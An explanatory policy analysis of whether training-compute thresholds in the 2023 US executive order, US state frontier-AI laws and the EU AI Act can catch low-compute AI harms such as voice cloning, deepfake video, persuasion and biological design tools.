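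For audio, Puri cites *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 1,212 people listened to recordings. By majority vote, the listeners identified 62 per cent of the fakes in WaveFake, a collection made with lightweight speech models. WaveFake was the hardest of the three collections tested. Listeners caught 67 and 76 per cent of the fakes in the other two, so Puri's figure of about 60 per cent is at the low end.

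Newer speech systems are more convincing, although this does not show in the overall average. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested 1,768 people on 138 systems. Listeners recognised 71 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 study with older systems, but only 61 per cent of those from commercial services and 66 per cent of those from systems that generate speech much as a language model generates text. Listeners had also become more suspicious of real recordings, judging 64 per cent of them correctly, down from 73 per cent.

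A fraudster doesn't always need a recording that would survive such a test. The victim only has to believe that a particular person is speaking, and usually hasn't been warned to expect fakes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a January 2024 fraud in which AI-generated participants in a video conference led the engineering company Arup to transfer $25 million.

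Speech models of this kind need little compute to run or train. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that clones voices in real time on a laptop or phone. It uses 100 million parameters for each token, 370 times fewer than DeepSeek's R1. *CLEAR* (2025) describes another speech model, which was trained in 118 hours on six consumer graphics cards. Even if each card had matched an A100's peak speed throughout, training would have used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than the training compute of one AlphaFold 2 model.

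Results for video are less consistent. In a test by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), reported in *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people recognised as fake 79 per cent of the clips that a model had animated from a picture, but only 43 per cent of those it had made from text. Shykula and colleagues, who used silent clips of a single person speaking, found the opposite pattern for two of their three open models. Their participants recognised 53 per cent of the fakes overall.

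The results by generator are more informative about compute:

| Generator | Starting point | Time per clip | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (commercial) | Text | Unknown | 77% |
| Veo 3.1 (commercial) | Text | Unknown | 47% |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | Text | 33 minutes | 52% |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | Real first frame | 33 minutes | 34% |
| LTX 2.3 (open) | Text | 3 minutes | 45% |
| LTX 2.3 (open) | Real first frame | 3 minutes | 25% |

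People also mistook 24 per cent of the real clips for fakes. LTX 2.3's clips that started from a real first frame were therefore about as convincing as real footage, even though LTX 2.3 was the fastest of the open models. Grok Imagine had the highest rating of the seven generators on a public ranking of video quality, yet people spotted its clips most easily. Each figure is based on about 100 to 130 judgements, so small differences may be due to chance. The gap between Grok Imagine and LTX is too large for chance to explain, and it remains when both start from text. For short clips of this kind, neither a generator's general quality nor the compute it uses per clip reliably predicts how well it deceives people.

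### Persuasion by small language models

Political persuasion is a harder test of a small model, because the model has to keep up an argument over several exchanges. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each model tried to change people's views on a political issue, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

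Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute shifted opinions by an extra 1.6 percentage points. Training after the main run could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team assumed had the same training compute, differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted opinions. On the fitted trend, compute would have to increase more than a hundredfold to produce a gain that large. Among models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, the team found no reliable link between compute and persuasion.

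The team also made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which they estimate used 50 times as much training compute. The small model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to 9. At each turn, it generated at least 12 possible replies, and a specially trained version of GPT-4o selected the one most likely to persuade. The result therefore supports Puri's argument less strongly than it first appears to, because someone running only the small model on a laptop would not achieve the same effect.

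Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. Puri's tenfold fall in model size reduces the compute needed to run a model, but part of it comes from developers training small models on far more text, which raises their training compute. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 8B but not a speech model like the one in *CLEAR*, which took less than a hundredth of that much compute to train.

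### Drone racing

As with chess, a simulator can supply endless practice at drone racing and score it exactly, by checking whether the drone passes each gate and how quickly. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a network entirely in simulation and then raced it on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion. The network's best time over three laps was 16.1 seconds, compared with 17.1 for Schaepper. It finished all five of their head-to-head races, while Schaepper completed an average of 53 per cent of the distance before crashing.

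Training such a network takes little compute. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an expert racing program that trained in about 8 hours on one gaming graphics card, although it flew only in a simulator. The camera-guided system in *SkyDreamer* (2025) took about 50 hours on part of one A100. A whole A100 running at peak speed would perform 5.6 × 10^19 operations in 50 hours, about half of Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero.

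A trained network can also run on the drone itself. Geles and colleagues used a motion-capture system to track every drone's position, so their method works only in a space equipped with one. SkyDreamer flew using only its own camera and a small onboard computer. Human professionals have also raced against similar systems. *On Your Own* (2025) compares an autonomous drone with three professional pilots, including a world champion, and some of those flights took place in an arena without tracking equipment.

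Drone-racing skill does not transfer easily, even to a slightly different race. In simulations by Geles and colleagues, networks trained to fly alone had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate when four of them raced together. The best network, trained against varied opponents, completed about 90 per cent of the distance in four-drone races but only 56 per cent in eight-drone races.

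Following a target would be a bigger change, because race gates stay still, look alike and are on a course that the network has practised, while a moving person or vehicle may hide, change direction or resemble others nearby. Following the right object reliably over time is also harder than recognising objects in single images, which takes few operations. The detector that Puri profiled for self-driving cars uses about 80 billion operations per image, roughly as many as a language model with 7 billion parameters uses for six tokens. The racing results show that a network can learn fast, precise flight with little training compute and run on a small chip, but not how much training a drone would need to pursue a target in unfamiliar surroundings.

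### Why a lower threshold would not help

Puri's central argument is that lowering the threshold enough to catch low-compute harms would also catch a great deal of legitimate work, because ordinary workloads take more compute than the harmful campaigns. The table compares Puri's estimates for five ordinary workloads with figures for two of the campaigns, calculated by applying the same 2-FLOP rule to Puri's ranges.

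| Workload | Type | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | Ordinary | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | Ordinary | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Phishing campaign | Harmful | 10^15 to 8 × 10^17 |
| Disinformation campaign | Harmful | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects during a four-hour drive | Ordinary | 10^16 to 10^17 |
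| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | Ordinary | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training an advertising recommendation system | Ordinary | 10^18 to 10^19 |

On these figures, the premise is wrong for call transcription and email screening. Even the smallest version of the disinformation campaign takes 100 times as much compute as the upper estimate for the call centre. The premise probably doesn't hold for the image campaign either. If each image took 10^13 FLOP, which an A100 at peak speed performs in about a thirtieth of a second, 100,000 images would take 10^18 FLOP, equal to the upper estimate for the protein study.

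But two of the estimates for ordinary uses look too low. Puri's email estimate assumes 1,000 employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, which makes 10 million tokens, but the calculation uses 800,000. Correcting this raises the total to about 10^16 FLOP. The call-centre estimate allows at most 170 million operations per second of speech. A model with 85 million parameters would use that many on a single token, and people usually say two or three words a second. Even if the call-centre estimate were raised a hundredfold, it would only equal the estimate for the smallest disinformation campaign.

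Puri's conclusion still holds because harmful and ordinary workloads overlap, so no compute threshold can separate them, whichever group needs more compute on average. A threshold of 10^16 FLOP would catch the disinformation campaign, but also the protein study, the recommendation system, the self-driving car and even someone who asked R1 for 14 long answers.

All these figures describe single jobs, whereas the compute thresholds for models in the United States and the European Union apply to training compute. Puri's comparison therefore doesn't directly test those thresholds. Training compute shows a similar overlap:

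| System | Use | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *SkyDreamer* | Drone racing | under 10^20 |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| NanoProof | Mathematical proofs | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| *CLEAR* | Speech | under 10^21 |
| AlphaFold 2, one model | Protein structures | 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General language | 7.5 × 10^23 |

A training-compute threshold low enough to cover the speech model would also cover AlphaFold 2, and one low enough to cover the racing drone would also cover a chess program and a small theorem prover. Far more developers could afford to train models of that size, so officials would have to review many more harmless systems for each dangerous one.

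Compute limits could still restrict harms that grow with scale, as Puri concedes for mass surveillance and drone swarms. A government running the car detector on one image a second from each of a million cameras would need 8 × 10^16 operations per second, enough to occupy more than 250 A100s at peak speed. The detector's training compute would be the same for one camera as for a million, so a limit on this kind of harm would have to apply to the computing power an operator uses.

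## The US order of 2023 and its separate line for biology

Regulators can catch more low-compute harms, without catching as much harmless work, by lowering the compute threshold in only one domain. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did this for biology, and it is the clearest attempt so far to vary a compute threshold by domain. The order applied its reporting duties to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

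President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and both thresholds lapsed with it. A later order revived one of the 2023 order's other biosecurity measures, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. That measure makes federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA from companies that screen customers' orders.

### What developers had to report

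The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. A company had to describe its training activities, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected the training and the parameters. It also had to describe its safety measures and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the company had to include any results it had on certain dangers, including biological weapons and software exploits. Companies therefore had to report a model that crossed a threshold, but these duties did not stop anyone from training or releasing it.

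The biology threshold did not fit well with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, work in a wide range of contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters, and few protein models fit that description. The thresholds applied to "any model" above them, which suggests that the drafters meant to include biological models anyway, but a developer could have disputed that reading.

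Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster would need at least 11.6 days to reach the general threshold, so the cluster reports gave officials a second way to learn who could train a model that large. The reports were less useful for biology because much smaller systems could reach its threshold of 10^23 operations. The same cluster could do so in 17 minutes, and ten A100 chips at peak speed could do so in about a year. Officials would have had to rely on biology developers to report their own models.

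Both thresholds were temporary, pending a definition from the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the rule as covering large clusters and models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and mentions no separate figure for biology. If that summary is complete, the rule would have ended the lower threshold even without the revocation. The department had already collected answers to a first survey of major developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised.

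### Which models crossed the lower threshold

Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biological sequence models soon after the order, with data up to January 2024. The one purely biological model it named above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap Research. It has 10^11 parameters and trained on 10^12 tokens, so the usual rule gives:

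6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is six times the threshold, and the true total may be higher, judging by the hardware. The developers trained the model on 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, long enough for 3.4 × 10^24 operations at peak speed. At the usual 30 to 50 per cent of peak, the total would be 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^24.

More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, including Meta's largest ESM2 model. Epoch AI found that training compute in this field had grown 8- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, many of these models' successors would have crossed the threshold within about a year. A later estimate put growth at 3.7-fold a year, at which a tenfold increase takes about 21 months. ESM3, which Biohub lists at more than 10^24 FLOP, exceeded the threshold at least tenfold.

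The order would probably not have produced a report on xTrimoPGLM-100B. Its reporting duties rested on a US law, the Defense Production Act, so they probably did not bind a Chinese university and company. A separate provision would have made US cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, but it was aimed at hacking and used only the 10^26 figure. The duties also suited biology poorly because they covered how companies protect their models' parameters, and most developers in the survey had released their models for anyone to download.

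Several influential tools were well below the threshold. Training one AlphaFold 2 model took 27 to 45 times less compute than the threshold, and even a full count of DeepMind's training runs would reach about a fifth of it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used AlphaFold as its example of the biological design tools that malicious users might exploit.

Even a protein language model trained on every known sequence could have stayed below 10^23 FLOP. To reach the threshold in one pass through those 1.4 × 10^12 tokens, it would need this many parameters:

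10^23 / (6 × 1.4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^10

A model with 12 billion parameters would reach the order's biology threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of data, would use 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and models of that size or smaller often rank mutations better than larger ones.

### The gap left by "primarily"

The word "primarily" left out general-purpose models that learn from biological data alongside much more text. Epoch AI took it to mean that biological data must make up the majority, and considered a model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about 10^13 tokens. The same 1.4 × 10^12 tokens of protein sequences would make up only 14 per cent of its data. At the same cost per token, the model would spend this much compute on proteins:

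0.14 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 14 times the biology threshold and more than twice the total training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B. But the developer would not have had to report the model, because its total compute would be a tenth of the general threshold and 86 per cent of its data would be non-biological.

Meta's Galactica, a 2022 language model for science with 120 billion parameters, was an early mixed model. Its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and included large protein and gene databases, but most of the data was text. Epoch AI concluded that it probably fell outside the lower threshold. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because a developer can add biological data to a model already trained on text. The order did not specify whether "primarily" referred to the fine-tuning data or to all the model's training data.

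A developer could also have exploited the gap deliberately. If it planned a purely biological run of 10^24 FLOP, it could have added slightly more text than it had biological data. Biology would then have been a minority of the training data, and the compute would have roughly doubled, still far below 10^26 FLOP. Any biological run of up to almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP could have avoided the reporting requirement this way.

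Epoch AI thought that a mixed model might match or beat smaller models trained only on biology, but it gave no test results comparing them. Much of what a mixed model learns from text may not help it with proteins. The order could cover mixed models by counting only the operations spent on biological data, but it would then also cover some ordinary chatbots. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the 10^23 threshold if 0.2 per cent of its data were biological.

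The biology threshold also applied only to sequence data, so a model trained mainly on protein shapes or laboratory measurements might have been exempt unless its training used more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Was there a reason for the factor of a thousand?

The order's definitions and reporting provisions give no reason for either number. CSET pointed out that models trained on biological data would face more oversight than general-purpose ones, and it saw the order as a sign of the White House's concern about biological risk. Neither CSET nor Epoch AI's survey reported a calculation behind the biology figure.

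One possible explanation is that the drafters set each threshold somewhat above the largest American models in its field. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the general threshold. Meta's largest ESM2 model used at least 10^22 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of the biology threshold. However, GPT-4 used only 35 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, and a biology threshold 35 times below the general one would have been about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 30 times the actual figure. That difference would need another justification, such as the severity of the possible harm. There is no public evidence that the drafters used either line of reasoning.

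There is a good case for some lower threshold for biological models. The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP was more than 150 times the estimated training compute of the largest biological model in the survey, so it would have missed the whole field. A deliberately caused pandemic could kill far more people than most other misuses of AI, so missing a warning could do great harm. A false alarm would have done little harm, because the order only required developers to report and few of them were near the threshold.

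The case against a separate compute line for biology is that model size is a poor guide to danger in that field. Larger protein models are better at some tasks and worse at others, and AlphaFold 2 owed much of its accuracy to data and design. Training data can also change a dangerous ability while compute stays almost the same. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews two examples. ESM3's developers found that it did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when they left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the genome model then did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing kind of data, its predictions about such viruses improved.

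These results come from only two models and measure test scores, not the ability to cause an outbreak. They are still evidence against using compute to rank biological models by threat, because a model can lose much of one sensitive skill without any meaningful change in its FLOP total. Reports triggered by compute would have been more useful for finding large, versatile protein models that officials should ask about than for ranking them, provided officials also asked what data the models were trained on.

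### Controls on data and ratings of tools

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most sensitive data before developers can train on it. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while new biological data is expensive and requires expertise to produce. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) supports part of this argument. It predicts that biological AI tools will continue to need large datasets to learn patterns that biologists cannot yet derive from known rules.

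The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from it:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
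| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread and survive | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | What makes viruses dangerous to humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would run their code there instead of downloading the data, and staff or software would check the results before releasing them. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the environment would also block the export of the parameters. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, but not for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

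The controls on a model would depend on the level of its training data, not on its training compute. A small model trained on level 4 data would face the strictest controls, while a model as large as ESM3 would face none if it used only level 0 data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists, whereas many earlier US rules on risky research applied only to institutions that received federal money.

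The main weakness is that the rules would cover only newly created data, so anyone could still train on the large collections already available. The scheme also rests on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of a virus to learn what makes it dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viruses function, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise widely from such data. They would lift the restrictions for a virus causing a major outbreak, since sharing data rapidly then has large public health benefits. This exception would have to take effect very quickly, when people are most worried about the virus.

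Others would rate the finished tools by what they can do. A January 2026 framework by Carter and Butchello for the Nuclear Threat Initiative would tier access to biological AI tools by each tool's risk, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Access controls matter more for these tools than for chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a biological model has no concept of a user's intentions and cannot refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

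Rating tools by function would let officials treat AlphaFold 2 differently from a tool of similar size that designs new sequences. But assessing each tool takes much more work than estimating its compute, and ratings would come too late to restrict access to a tool that people have already downloaded. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, for new high-impact capabilities.

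### State laws without a biology threshold

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that keep the 10^26 threshold but have no lower one for biology. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three laws' threshold definitions as materially identical. California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

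The state laws are clearer than the order about which compute to count. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the California law, which requires developers to add the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original training run. A covered model must also have been trained on a broad dataset, produce general outputs and be adaptable to many different tasks. ESM3 used about a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and a future protein model that exceeds it might still not be general enough to be covered.

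All three laws add a revenue test. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford these duties but doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

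Biology does appear in the laws as a possible harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk to include a model's expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. California and Illinois use nearly the same definition. Harm caused together with other software counts if the large model contributed materially, so the laws could cover a general-purpose agent that operates a small biological tool, but would not cover a person who ran the same tool without the agent.

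California lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to an Assembly committee analysis. In the law's opening findings, they accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Its task is to keep the definitions focused on the frontier of general-purpose AI, so a separate threshold for biology would probably need a new law.

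## The EU AI Act and its test of generality

The European Union's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model is general-purpose. Above the higher one, 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Neither threshold applies to a specialised system, even if it was trained with more compute than most chatbots.

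The higher threshold is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. These don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

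These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment left the 10^25 threshold and the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses and monitors codes of practice.

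### Where the lower threshold came from

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided it could not list all the relevant tasks, so it looked for a test that developers could easily apply. The Act's introductory text suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute combines both quantities in one number.

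To choose that number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that several of its original examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached even the higher figure, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

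The eight models also show that classifying a model by parameters can give the opposite result from classifying it by compute. The largest had 3.8 billion parameters but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which left it below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The smallest had 600 million parameters, fewer than the Act's introductory text suggests for a general-purpose model, but training on 36 trillion tokens took it above the threshold.

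### Output and breadth

Besides meeting the Commission's compute criterion, a model must generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text. Program code counts as text. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video models narrower, but flexible enough to qualify because they can produce whatever a user describes.

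Even a model that meets both halves is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well. The guidelines give these examples, all trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Meets the compute and output criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad web data | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
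| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

The Commission treats the image sharpener as meeting the criterion because it produces images, although the criterion's wording covers only images made from text. The sharpener still does not count as a general-purpose model, because sharpening is a narrow task. The music model meets the criterion because sung lyrics count as speech, but it is also excluded because its use is narrow. The chess program does not meet the criterion, since it produces neither language nor images, and its narrow range of tasks would also exclude it.

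Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. Breadth is therefore the legal test, while compute and output are quick ways to estimate it.

The same reasoning applies to systems from earlier sections. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, meets the criterion and has broad uses. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs as code, took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 30 times as much. If Google DeepMind sold it in the EU, it would meet the criterion and exceed the systemic-risk threshold, but it would probably fall outside both sets of duties because it only proves theorems. ESM3 used more than 10^24 FLOP, but it doesn't meet the output half of the criterion because its outputs are proteins.

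The guidelines don't specify how many tasks count as a wide range, or how different the tasks must be. This matters most for models between the two extremes, such as one trained mainly to write code. The Commission says it may use benchmarks to judge generality in future.

### Which operations count

For the lower threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, however, it must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

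Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model. It also uses an existing model with 100 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of private training text, and keeps the best tenth. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, writing the text takes:

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, just below. The Commission requires the full count because the developer had to generate all the text to find the best tenth. However, it doesn't require developers to count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, this exemption would let the developer get back below the threshold by publishing the text.

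The count also excludes compute used to train teacher models for distillation, train reward models, test safety, and run experiments that were useful only for what the developer learned from them. A model distilled from a frontier model can therefore have much of that model's skill while its counted compute stays far below 10^25 FLOP.

Developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If they expect it to exceed 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If they expect it to stay below, they must keep monitoring the total, because later training by the same developer counts as part of the same model. By this rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a continuation of Kimi K3, and its extra reinforcement learning would add to K3's total.

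### When a modified model counts as new

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become responsible for the result. As a guide, the Commission normally treats the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 8B, one-third is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A company that continued to train all 8 billion parameters would reach this after:

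2.5 × 10^23 / (6 × 8 × 10^9) = 5.2 × 10^12 tokens

That is a third of the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its Qwen students on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on that many tokens would take 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/1,300 of the guide figure.

The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. With a fixed FLOP figure, a company could be responsible for a large model after a minor change but not for a small model after a major one. However, a little fine-tuning can considerably change a particular skill, as the results on mathematics and biology showed. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently exceed the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly for the future. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection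 on the Act proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead of by compute.

If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses one-third of the relevant threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The substitute can be much stricter than the normal rule. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4, one-third of the training compute would be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the substitute.

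A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

### What happens to specialised systems

The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A specialised system therefore cannot pose systemic risk in the legal sense, no matter how dangerous it is or how much compute was used to train it. Unlike the 2023 US executive order, the Act has no separate compute threshold for biological models.

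Other parts of the Act can still apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It bans some uses and classes others as high-risk, such as safety components in certain products. The July 2026 amendment added a ban on systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. It has no compute threshold, so it could cover a program like DeepNude, which ran on very little compute.

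The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately mainly because other companies build them into many products. Those companies need to understand the models, and the original developers are best placed to explain and test them. A model that only forecasts the weather has a known use, so lawmakers can write rules for that use.

This reasoning works less well for a specialised system whose ordinary use is harmless but whose misuse could cause severe harm. A protein-design tool sold for research might fall under none of the Act's banned or high-risk uses, and laws on weapons or laboratory safety might apply only once someone misused it. The Act could also require extensive testing of a general-purpose agent but not of the biological tool it operates.

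Extending the 10^23 FLOP threshold to all specialised systems would be a poor way to close the gap, because it would cover image sharpeners and weather models but still miss AlphaFold 2. The gap exists mainly because there is no test for dangerous specialised capabilities, and lowering the threshold would not create one.

### Exceptions around 10^25

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. DeepSeek's R1 shows why this power is useful, because it came close to OpenAI's o1 with an estimated training compute of less than half the threshold. The power doesn't extend to specialised systems, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

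A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply evidence, such as test results or forecasts based on scaling laws, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The level of capability that counts as most advanced also rises over time. A new model that used as much compute as GPT-4 but was no more capable would exceed the threshold, yet it would have a good case for exemption.

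### Keeping, raising or supplementing the threshold

Erben, Negele and colleagues argue for keeping compute as the first test in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. They consider compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before release, partly because outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Training cost also rises with compute, so the heavier duties fall mainly on developers with large budgets.

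Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. The threshold would therefore have to rise as more models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI projects ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, which suggests that the current threshold may already be too low for that purpose.

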